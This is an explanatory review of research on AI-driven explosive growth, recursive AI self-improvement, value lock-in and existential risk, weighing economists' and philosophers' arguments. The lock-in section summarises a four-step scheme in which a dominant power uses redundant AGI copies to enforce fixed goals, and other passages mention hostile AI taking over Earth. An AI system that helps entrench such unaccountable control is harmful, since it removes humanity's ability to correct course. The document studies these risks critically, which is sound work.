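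One argument for accelerating growth combines the effects of more machines and more research. Bloom's figures for the US economy imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. If machines did all the work and research, doubling their number would also double research effort. Output would then double if the extra machines alone raised it by 60 percent (1.25 × 1.6 = 2), and any larger increase would make growth accelerate. This threshold is low, since a second identical factory with its own machine workforce should produce nearly as much as the first, unless land, energy or materials run short.

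Another of their models leaves out new ideas and covers only how fast an economy could build machine workers. They assume that the human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second and that AI software running at the same rate could match a worker. At the hardware prices they used, a machine worker would cost about $15,000. Growth would then exceed 30 percent a year if the economy saved at least a fifth of its output, which many countries already do.

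That result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation it takes to match a human brain. If matching a worker took ten times as much computation, each machine worker would cost 150,000 dollars, and by the same formula the economy would have to save everything it produced. Falling hardware prices would offset some of the increase. The model supports the claim that explosive growth doesn't need a stream of brilliant inventions more strongly than the claim that such growth will happen.

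Erdil and Besiroglu also considered nine objections. They thought regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally require lasting coordination between countries with strong reasons to go ahead. They found many of the other objections too vague about numbers. Someone who objects that land or energy is scarce, for instance, also has to estimate how much growth the scarcity would still allow.

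### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a related forecast about technology rather than output. They think AI will more likely than not produce as much technological progress in less than a decade as the last hundred years did. Their argument compares how fast two kinds of research effort grow.

Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, by multiplying the growth in computing power available to run the systems (about 2.5-fold) by the growth in how efficiently the systems use it (about tenfold). At first this adds little to total research effort, because AI contributes a small share of it. Once AI contributes as much as people do, which they expect within two decades, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

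They then use Jones's equation to estimate that research effort would need to increase 600-fold over the decade. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. At 4 percent a year, research effort would normally grow about 50-fold in a century. Making the same progress in a decade would take about ten times as much effort again, or a 500-fold increase, and somewhat more if researchers duplicate one another's work.

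In the cautious scenario, AI reaches human level just as limited electricity supplies stop developers from training larger models, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in ten years. In the aggressive scenario, neither limit applies and the ten-year increase is about 100 trillion-fold. Because even the cautious figure is far above 600, the conclusion could hold even if the estimated growth rates were very wrong. It depends more on the assumption that AI can do almost all of the thinking that research requires.

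They accept that research also needs experiments, equipment and waiting. A drug trial takes years no matter how many researchers design it. To allow for this, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, but give no data to support the size of that adjustment. They expect AI to choose experiments far more carefully, reuse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulation.

They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so great advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. This is reasonable as a way to count discoveries, but less convincing as a claim about how people live, since a sick person can't use a theorem in place of a treatment. Economists who study automation have a standard way to describe how much such substitution is possible. When little is possible, a slow field can limit overall progress instead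 of only delaying it.

### Tasks that still need people

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may depend less on what machines do well than on the essential tasks that remain hard to improve. For example, farm productivity rose enormously, which made food cheap and shrank farming's share of the economy, but it did not speed up services such as haircuts or court cases.

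How much the slow tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. At 0, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra output from one is useless without more from the other. At 1, a large enough gain in some tasks can always make up for a lack of progress in others.

Suppose that 90 percent of tasks become automatic and 10 percent still need people. Let a be the output of each automated task and h the output of each human task, with both starting at 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, total output is

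1 ÷ (0.9/a + 0.1/h)

If machines multiply a by 1,000 and h stays at 1, output rises only to 9.9. However large a becomes, output can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. But if the elasticity is 1, the formula is a^0.9 × h^0.1. Multiplying a by 1,000 then raises output about 500-fold, and output can keep growing without limit as a increases.

The tenfold limit assumes that the people whose tasks became automatic do nothing afterwards. If they all move into the remaining tasks, ten times as many people do each of those, h rises to 10, and the ceiling becomes 100. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a general formula for this second case: output can grow by at most a factor of (1 − share automated)^(−1/(1 − elasticity)). With 90 percent of tasks automated, the ceilings are as follows:

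| Elasticity of substitution | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.61 (Tadepalli's central value) | 37-fold | 370-fold |
| 0.8 | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |
| 1 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Small differences in a number nobody knows precisely therefore matter a great deal. The real figure for the freed workers probably lies between the two columns, because a redundant driver can't quickly become a surgeon.

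A ceiling also limits the total gain more than it limits the speed. An economy growing by 30 percent a year takes almost nine years to grow tenfold, so growth could be explosive for several years before reaching a ceiling at that level. A tenfold rise in output per person would still be worth comparing with industrialisation, which raised it about thirtyfold over two centuries. The bottleneck objection is much stronger against growth that accelerates for many decades than against a single very large jump.

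The ceiling rises as machines take over more tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year raises it by about 2 percent a year, close to the actual growth of rich countries. This is how Aghion, Jones and Jones reconcile two centuries of automation with steady growth. It also implies that growth would speed up only if automation did, and that another impressive machine is no reason to expect faster growth.

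In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a change in official statistics. He reasoned that if it were near, productivity growth should be rising and a growing share of income should be going to the owners of capital instead of to workers. Most of his tests were negative. Where a trend did move in the predicted direction, it would have taken about a century to reach the critical level. This is good evidence that no such change was under way in the years he studied. But his data predate current AI systems, and national statistics would show the change clearly only after machines had taken over much of the work.

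### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies

Daron Acemoglu's forecast is far lower than any of these. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. The calculation has three steps:

1. About 20 percent of the tasks in the US economy are ones that AI could affect.
2. Firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of those within ten years, which makes 4.6 percent of all tasks.
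3. AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent, and 4.6 percent × 14.4 percent is 0.66 percent.

Acemoglu lowered the estimate to 0.53 percent because later uses of AI would involve harder tasks than the early studies had measured. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* They put figures from other studies into Acemoglu's framework and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, who on average expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years.

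Acemoglu and Davidson contradict each other less than they appear to. Acemoglu counted savings on existing tasks over one decade and left out the possibility that AI would do scientific research. Davidson asked what would happen by 2100 if machines could replace people at nearly everything. Someone could accept both and expect a decade of modest gains followed by explosive growth. The inputs to Acemoglu's second and third steps also go out of date quickly, because they describe what AI could do, and at what price, around 2023. Even so, ten times his estimate would be a good technology boom, far short of 30 percent growth a year.

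### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the intelligence explosion itself. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he examines the claim that self-improving AI would improve at an accelerating rate until it was far more intelligent than people. He thinks this needs very strong evidence, because few processes accelerate for long, and he gives several reasons to expect the opposite:

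- Good ideas become harder to find, in AI as in other fields.
- Any part of the process that AI cannot speed up will come to limit the whole.
- Chips and power supplies have physical limits.
- Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady, roughly linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

The last of these depends on the scale of measurement. If each extra chess point took ten times as much computing power but also made a player ten times as useful, linear progress in points would be exponential progress in usefulness. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how much more research gets done when AI improves, because the answer doesn't depend on the units.

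The models by Cunningham and colleagues support Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, which can occur inside AI research as well as in the wider economy. Suppose training a system involves two steps of equal cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step became free, the total cost would only halve. Some programs also have little room for improvement. One that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever is easy to test and then slows down.

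The available estimates of the returns to research effort tend to count against Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find too quickly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. But for two of the three areas, the 90 percent interval includes values below 1, which would support him. Researchers also made these estimates while computing power was growing fast, so they may have credited better software with gains that came from more hardware.

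Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress could accelerate if AI did all the research and the central estimates held. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which makes little practical difference. The bigger assumption is that nothing else slows progress. Frontier training runs (those that produce the most advanced models) can take three months or more. One analysis that Chan and colleagues cite implies that an explosion from software alone is impossible if experiments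 must grow in proportion to those runs to be informative, but nobody knows whether they must.

Ord reaches a more limited conclusion than Thorstad. In the usual equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that other, equally simple equations give faster-than-exponential growth without ever reaching infinity. He also points out that each round of self-improvement takes some time. Progress could reach infinity only if that time shrank towards zero, and once rounds can get no shorter, growth must become less extreme. Growth could still easily be fast enough to matter to the turning-point argument.

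### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback directly in September 2026. They asked whether AI would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. For this to happen, the product of three quantities must be greater than 1:

- The return to research, meaning how fast AI software becomes more efficient compared with how fast research effort grows. Each has roughly tripled every year, which gives about 1.
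- The effect of better AI on research effort, for which there is almost no evidence.
- The effect of more efficient software on AI's capability. This is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests.

Each extra point on the index must therefore raise the productivity of AI research by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

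Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive, or about 9 percent more productive per point. For the loop to sustain itself, the gain over the same 16 points would have had to be roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet that strong, although it seems to be getting stronger.

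The 9 percent estimate is likely to contain errors in both directions. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent a point. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI at first helped very little. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 19 percent a point, and the loop would recently have crossed the threshold. The calculation therefore can't show whether the loop is weak or has just become strong.

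According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

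Those findings are consistent. Suppose AI did 26 percent of research tasks instantly and for free, and people moved to the rest. By Tadepalli's formula, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast if tasks could not substitute for one another, and about 1.8 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5. This is a rough guide, because AI also helps people with the other 74 percent. The 80 percent figure is an even weaker guide to the overall pace, because writing code is just one part of research. Outsiders can't check the 26 percent figure, because Anthropic rated 378 categories of work but published only the totals.

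Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, and think newer systems are probably approaching it. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Some of them work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, which gives them unusual knowledge of the subject and, in some cases, a commercial interest in how people see it.

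In a later estimate, published on 27 October 2026, Tadepalli argues that a self-sustaining explosion needs two kinds of progress at once. AI must take over new research tasks quickly enough, or people become the bottleneck. The efficiency of running AI must also improve quickly enough, or developers spread the same computing power more thinly over more tasks. Each kind of progress needs a return above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, which is just above that threshold.

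When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one. A more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of the simulations. The high figure for taking over tasks is somewhat doubtful, because he assumes that the difficulty of a research task for AI depends only on how long it takes a person. Choosing a good question may take a researcher ten minutes and still be too hard for a system that can program for days. His model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training.

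Tadepalli's result is consistent with the finding of Cunningham and colleagues. They estimated how strong the feedback has been so far, while he asked whether it would eventually become self-sustaining if AI kept improving at recent rates. Both results depend on how quickly software is becoming more efficient inside the leading companies. That rate isn't known, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of about ten.

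Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research would not guarantee explosive economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI software more efficient, from the broad abilities that most paid work requires. Narrow abilities can improve within hours through trial and error on a computer. Learning to run a hospital or build a railway depends on slower and messier evidence, so AI could become extremely good at improving AI years before most people's living conditions changed.

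## How different the future could be, and whether the difference would last

Growth figures measure how much an economy produces, but not what kind of lives people lead in it. Writers on this subject describe futures ranging from human extinction to lives far longer and happier than any in history. Some fear a vast civilisation full of suffering more than they fear extinction. Step 3 of the argument depends on how wide the range really is, and step 4 depends on whether events early in the transition would still matter long afterwards.

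### The range of possible futures

Industrialisation helped cut the share of children who die from nearly half to about 4 percent, so a second gain of that size would have to come from something else. Preventing ageing is the obvious candidate. In rich countries a ten-year-old has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within the year, and someone who kept that risk for life would live about 10,000 years on average. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021), thinks enough scientific progress could probably eliminate ageing. Technology might also let people adjust their own moods, which could matter more to them than another rise in income.

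The number of people could grow even more than their welfare. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) note in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and that ordinary stars will keep forming for trillions. Their cautious estimate is 10^14 future lives, more than 800 times the number of people born so far, and their main estimate is 10^24.

The largest estimates in this literature assume that many future people will be digital. A computer might, for example, simulate a particular human brain in detail and connect it to a virtual body. Nobody can do this yet, but if someone could, a firm might copy its best engineer a thousand times for the price of the hardware. Each copy could live through a year of work in a week on a fast enough computer, be restored from a backup after an accident, and travel between planets as a radio signal. Whoever ran the computer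 could also watch her constantly, alter her, or copy her against her will.

All this assumes that a simulated brain would be conscious, as Karnofsky believes. People often defend this view by imagining that someone's neurons are replaced one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job. She would go on talking and acting as before, and it is hard to say at which replacement her experience would stop. The philosopher John Searle replied that a computer simulation of a storm makes nothing wet, so a simulation of a mind need not feel anything. If Searle is right, even a galaxy full of digital people would have no conscious beings among them, and humanity would die out if it replaced itself with software.

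Humanity could also survive under a permanent tyranny. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. In *Better Futures* (2025), he distinguishes surviving from flourishing, and argues that a civilisation might avoid every catastrophe and still achieve only a small part of what it could have.

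Other writers worry most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than anything Earth has seen. In *Avoiding the Worst*, Tobias Baumann (2022) describes three ways this could happen. Suffering could be a by-product of something useful, as it is in factory farming. Someone could inflict it on purpose, out of cruelty or to carry out a threat. Or it could arise naturally, as it does among wild animals, and spread if people took wildlife to other planets.

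### Inferring the next change from past suffering

Evidence of past suffering supports part of the argument that the next transition is important, because it shows that human welfare can differ enormously between periods. History also shows that a society can commit a grave wrong for centuries while most of its members see nothing amiss.

Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that it would be surprising if our society were free of serious moral wrongs. Almost every past society took part in slavery, conquest, persecution or something comparable, and most people at the time thought it acceptable. Williams adds that a society can go wrong in many separate ways, such as misjudging which beings matter or what we owe to strangers. If a society faces ten such questions and has an independent 90 percent chance of being right on each, its chance of being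 right on all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Real moral errors are probably correlated, which would raise that figure, but the general point doesn't depend on exact numbers. Williams recommends putting more effort into looking for such errors and keeping institutions flexible enough to correct them.

None of this shows whether the next change will be for better or worse. Only two earlier transitions were of comparable size, and their effects were mixed. Children in many places grew less well after the change to farming. Industrialisation made human lives much better and the lives of farmed animals much worse.

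The reasons for these changes are more informative than the tally. Hardly anyone wanted children to die of fever, so people largely stopped it once they could. Chickens suffer in crowded sheds because cheap meat is useful to the people who have power over them. More powerful technology tends to remove suffering that nobody wants, but it can increase suffering that someone benefits from. A lot therefore depends on whether the most numerous minds of the future can defend their own interests.

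### Hope for the future and the case against it

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), Jacy Reese Anthis sets out arguments for and against expecting a good future. Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies how societies come to care about more kinds of beings. The hopeful case begins with moral progress. People have become less violent and less oppressive as they have become richer, and their stated values have changed along with their behaviour. Most people want good things more than bad ones, at least for themselves, and technology helps them get what they want. Cooperation also tends to benefit those who take part. If future engineers can choose which minds to build, they may be able to make digital workers that cannot suffer.

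Anthis replies to most of these points. Moral progress has mainly benefited humans, who can protest, vote and strike. Small, strange digital minds might have nothing to bargain with. He also lists reasons why someone might deliberately create minds that suffer, including labour, experiments, entertainment, revenge and threats. For example, a ruler might threaten to torture simulated copies of a rival unless the rival gave up territory. Threats work best when nobody has to carry them out, though, and a firm policy of ignoring them might discourage them. Evolution may produce more suffering than happiness, and competition among AI systems might do the same. Happiness may also be harder to produce than misery, because a good life needs many things to go right and one serious problem can ruin it.

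Anthis scored each argument and combined the scores in several ways. The value of human expansion into space came out highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent, weakly positive 30 percent, and almost never highly positive. He tells readers to be very sceptical of all such estimates, including his own. His scores are one person's judgements, and the arguments overlap, so someone else could group them differently and get another total. But his list does show that people who expect a good future need to argue for it with more than past progress.

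The answer also depends on how much suffering counts against happiness. Anthis gives a unit of suffering the same weight as a unit of happiness. Some philosophers hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. On that view, almost any very large future would be bad, because it would almost certainly contain some extreme suffering.

If the expected value of the long-run future is near zero, preventing extinction loses most of its importance to longtermists, and making the future better becomes the more valuable aim. But efforts to improve the far future can only succeed if their effects last.

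### How a society could become permanent

The standard doubt about whether people today can make a lasting difference is that, given enough time, later events will cancel the effects of anything they do. MacAskill calls this the "wash out" objection. He says that answering it requires finding effects that meet three conditions: history could easily have gone another way, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and people can predict whether it makes the future better or worse.

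In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. A locked-in society can still change. For example, if a country's rulers guaranteed that it would alternate between boom and bust for ever, that pattern would be locked in.

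Many past rulers wanted to keep their societies from ever changing, but failed. Karnofsky asks what stopped them, and whether new technology would remove each obstacle.

A lot changes when rulers die and power passes to their heirs. Digital rulers would not age, and biological ones might not either, so a person who held power during the transition could still hold it a million years later.

New generations also bring new values. If the people in charge could design their successors, they could choose what those successors wanted. MacAskill thinks this makes the usual picture of dictatorship outdated, because a regime whose citizens were designed to love it would not need to watch them. The same power could halt moral progress in a free society. If each generation of parents and engineers made sure the next shared its views, nobody would grow up inclined to question those views.

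People also change their minds as they age. MacAskill expects future people to be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party member might have to do the same with her political beliefs to prove her loyalty.

Even a long-lived ruler can't see everything that happens or make every official follow orders, which is why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concentrate on institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can. MacAskill summarises how a dominant power might use it:

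1. Train an AGI to understand a written constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Put the AGI in charge, or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. Wake an original copy from time to time to check that the working versions still have the same goals.

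Copying matters because it allows error correction. Suppose three computers store the same digit, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting it between checks. If they restore the digit by majority vote, an error survives only if at least two copies are corrupted between the same checks, which happens about 3 times in a million. With five copies, it happens about once in 100 million. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and a majority vote wouldn't correct a flaw that every copy shares. The calculation shows only that the text and the machine's software would last. Step 1 assumes that developers can give an AI exactly the goals they intend, which they can't yet do reliably. If they get the goals slightly wrong, this procedure would preserve the mistake.

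Natural disasters and new inventions have upset many regimes too. An advanced society could protect itself against most disasters. It might also run out of important inventions, so that no new weapon or means of communication could undermine the people in charge. And a government that wants to improve its citizens' lives would have less reason to keep changing things if it came to believe little improvement was left to make.

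Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove competition between societies, because however well a government controls its own people, another government can attack it. He suggests three ways this pressure might end. Whoever first automated research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months and take over. The great powers could divide up the galaxy and agree to leave one another alone. Settlements in space might also turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. Hanson, who had criticised Karnofsky on this point, expects competition to continue. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he adds that a power which dominated Earth's civilisation would still meet alien rivals in about a billion years. This is a good objection to saying that its dominance would last "for ever", but a billion years is long enough for step 4.

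Karnofsky calls his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and among the less developed parts of his series. He thinks most of his case would hold without it, because this could still be the last century in which humans as we know them shape what comes after them. He also argues that continued competition might have a predictable result, with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings filling the galaxy. In his view, if this century determines whether the future is locked in, ruthlessly competitive or truly open, that would itself be a very lasting effect.

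He also argues that an open society has endless chances to become closed, while a closed one may stay closed indefinitely. If the chance of closing is 1 percent a century, the probability that it happens within 500 centuries is over 99 percent. The arithmetic holds if closing really is irreversible. But it supports the view that lock-in will happen eventually far better than the view that it will happen soon, and people alive now would have unusual influence only if it happens soon. Karnofsky partly answers this by noting that digital people could run much faster than humans, so a lot of "time" could pass before 2100.

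MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. Both are personal judgements, like Anthis's scores.

### Lasting institutions and persistence studies

No human institution has lasted nearly as long as these arguments require. When Qin Shi Huang unified China in 221 BCE, he called himself the First Emperor and expected his line to rule for ten thousand generations. It lost power about 15 years later. Chinese governments chose officials by examination for about 1,300 years, with interruptions, and the Catholic Church has existed for nearly 2,000. But even 2,000 years is only 1/500,000 of a billion years, and institutions often last by changing. The medieval Church condemned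 lending at interest and tolerated slavery, while the modern Church accepts lending at interest and condemns slavery.

Economists have tried to measure how long the effects of past events last. *Persistence studies*, a survey of ten leading economics journals, covers papers that explain an outcome, usually a present-day one, by permanent features of a place or by events at least 100 years earlier. Well-known examples report that German towns that massacred Jews in the Middle Ages supported the Nazis more strongly, and that the parts of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade are poorer today.

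Many of these results may be statistical accidents, because places near each other tend to be alike. If medieval violence and modern voting both happen to differ between two halves of a country, they will appear connected even if the violence had no effect on the voting. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrated this with an imaginary map of 250 towns. They gave each town a "historical" number and a "modern" number. They generated the two sets separately, but made neighbouring towns similar within each set. They then tested for a link using a t-statistic, which compares the size of an apparent effect with its uncertainty. By convention, a value beyond about 2 counts as significant, and chance alone should produce one about 5 percent of the time. In their simulations, 38 percent of the values were beyond 2, and 8 percent were beyond 4.

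Conley and Kelly then re-examined a leading result from each of 30 published studies. When they added simple controls for geographical trends, 11 of the 30 were no longer significant. With their full method, only 2 were significant at the 5 percent level, though most of the original studies had reported a probability of 1 in 1,000 or less that chance alone would produce such a result. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Morgan Kelly had earlier applied basic checks of this kind to 25 studies and found that they typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

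These results leave open whether the past has lasting effects. Conley and Kelly stress that the data are too weak to tell. In *Persistence – Myth and Mystery*, Hans-Joachim Voth, who co-wrote the study of medieval massacres, questions the critiques and concludes that persistence is real. Jaime Sevilla's *Persistence* (2023) reviews seven papers on effects that parents pass on to their descendants and finds moderate evidence for such effects.

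The outcome of this dispute matters little for step 4, because even if every one of these studies were right, they would show effects that lasted centuries or a few millennia and were often weak. History therefore gives almost no direct support to lock-in over millions of years. MacAskill answers that past change is a poor guide, just as we can't infer from a spinning roulette wheel that the ball will never settle. That is fair, but it means the case for lock-in depends on predictions about technologies that don't yet exist.

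We can expect extinction to last without predicting any new technology, because it has many precedents, such as the dodo. MacAskill still thinks that human extinction would change the distant future less than people assume. If most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild a civilisation on Earth at over 50 percent. If no species did so, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50 percent. That leaves about a 25 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5) that extinction would leave our part of the universe empty. If the replacement civilisation were as good as ours, preventing extinction would be worth about a quarter as much as it first seems.

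### The time of perils

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity entered a period of unusually high existential risk in 1945, when it first tested an atomic bomb. He estimates a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century. He attributes most of that risk to unaligned AI (1 in 10), meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, followed by engineered pandemics (1 in 30). He gives nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural causes together 1 in 10,000.

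The figure for natural causes has the best support. Our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 in 1,000 per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.999^3,000, or about 5 percent. We have no such record for AI or engineered pathogens, and estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 1 percent.

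Ord thinks this period can last only a few centuries. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries, so unless people reduce the risk, humanity probably won't survive. He hopes for what he calls existential security, a state in which the risk is low and stays low. People could then spend a long time working out what to do with the future before doing anything irreversible. But the period could end in either disaster or safety, and the argument doesn't show which is more likely.

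### Thorstad's objection

Most people would assume that the higher the risk, the more valuable it is to reduce it. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows that this can be wrong. He starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v. Each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

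With a risk of 20 percent, this comes to only 4 centuries' worth of value. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is 999.

Now suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting any later risk.

1. If people survive this century, they gain its value, v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r. These add up to v/r.
2. Cutting the risk from r to (1 − f)r raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r.
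3. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, which equals f × v.

The r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth the same whether r is high or low, because a higher risk also makes the future after this century less valuable. Halving a 20 percent risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v. Halving a 2 percent risk raises the chance by only 1 point, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is also 0.5v. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than one extra century.

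If each century contains 10 billion lives and the risk stays at 20 percent per century, the expected number of future lives is only about 40 billion. This contradicts calculations that begin with 10^14 future lives, which would take 10,000 centuries, and count a tiny cut in risk as a million lives saved. Anyone who uses the larger figure has already assumed that the risk will fall a long way.

Reducing risk in every century at once doesn't help much. When the risk is 20 percent per century, a 10 percent cut in all future centuries would still gain only five ninths of v. Thorstad also considers the case where the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed. Cutting a risk r by a fraction f then gains f × v/r, so a 10 percent cut is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20 percent and 50v when it is 0.2 percent. Faster growth raises both figures, but it raises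 the low-risk figure by a larger factor.

These growth patterns leave out a sudden jump in value, which the claim about size predicts. Suppose every century after this one is worth 1,000v, because it holds far more people or much better lives, and the risk stays at 20 percent forever. Survival is then worth v + 4 × 1,000v, or 4,001v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, so the gain is about 80v instead of 0.1v. A large enough jump can therefore restore most of the importance of survival, even in a permanently dangerous world. But if the jump makes later centuries worse than nothing, the same calculation makes survival a loss.

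Thorstad thinks the best reply to his objection is the time of perils, in which the risk stays high for N centuries and then drops. The gain from a cut in this century's risk becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S

where S is the value of a safe future, worked out with the lower risk. The second term matters most. It is the chance that the cut makes the difference between dying now and reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. With a present risk of 20 percent and a cut of one tenth, Thorstad gets these results, in multiples of v:

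| Risk per century once the danger has passed | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The danger has to pass quickly, and the later risk has to be very low. The bottom row matches Ord's estimate of natural risk, and even that would give humanity only about a million more years on average. To expect a billion years, people would need to reduce the risk to about 1 in 10 million per century. If two dangerous centuries came before that, the same small cut would be worth about 160,000v.

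Figures that large create a difficulty for Thorstad as well. He argues that the time of perils is not well supported, which is weaker than showing that it is extremely unlikely. Someone who gives this last version of it a 1 percent chance still gets an expected gain of about 1,600v. To avoid that conclusion, they would have to assign a far lower probability or refuse to base their judgment on small chances of vast rewards. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion from different models in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He finds that longtermism does well for people who simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible views of the world its advantage depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical rewards.

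### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Like Parfit, Sagan thought that settling other planets would make humanity safer. Thorstad agrees that it would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but on Ord's figures natural causes make up less than a thousandth of the total risk. A hostile AI able to take over Earth could probably reach Mars, and so could a group able to spread an engineered disease. Settlements light years apart would be safer, but they are many millennia in the future, and the table shows how little there is to gain if the time of perils is long. Other writers fear that settlements would go to war and increase the danger. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, doubts that dealing with risks one by one can solve the problem either.

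Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent with new powers and little self-control, who may still grow up. Thorstad answers that they give few details, and he tries to supply some. Several countries contain at least 5 percent of the world's people. If such a country merged into a world government, its leaders would have at most twenty times as many people to protect and so, in his view, at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. This probably underestimates what unity could do. Two rival governments may both want to stop an arms race but be unable to trust each other. A common government would remove that problem even if nobody cared more about the future. Thorstad is right, though, that nobody has shown how such a government would come about or why it would stay wise.

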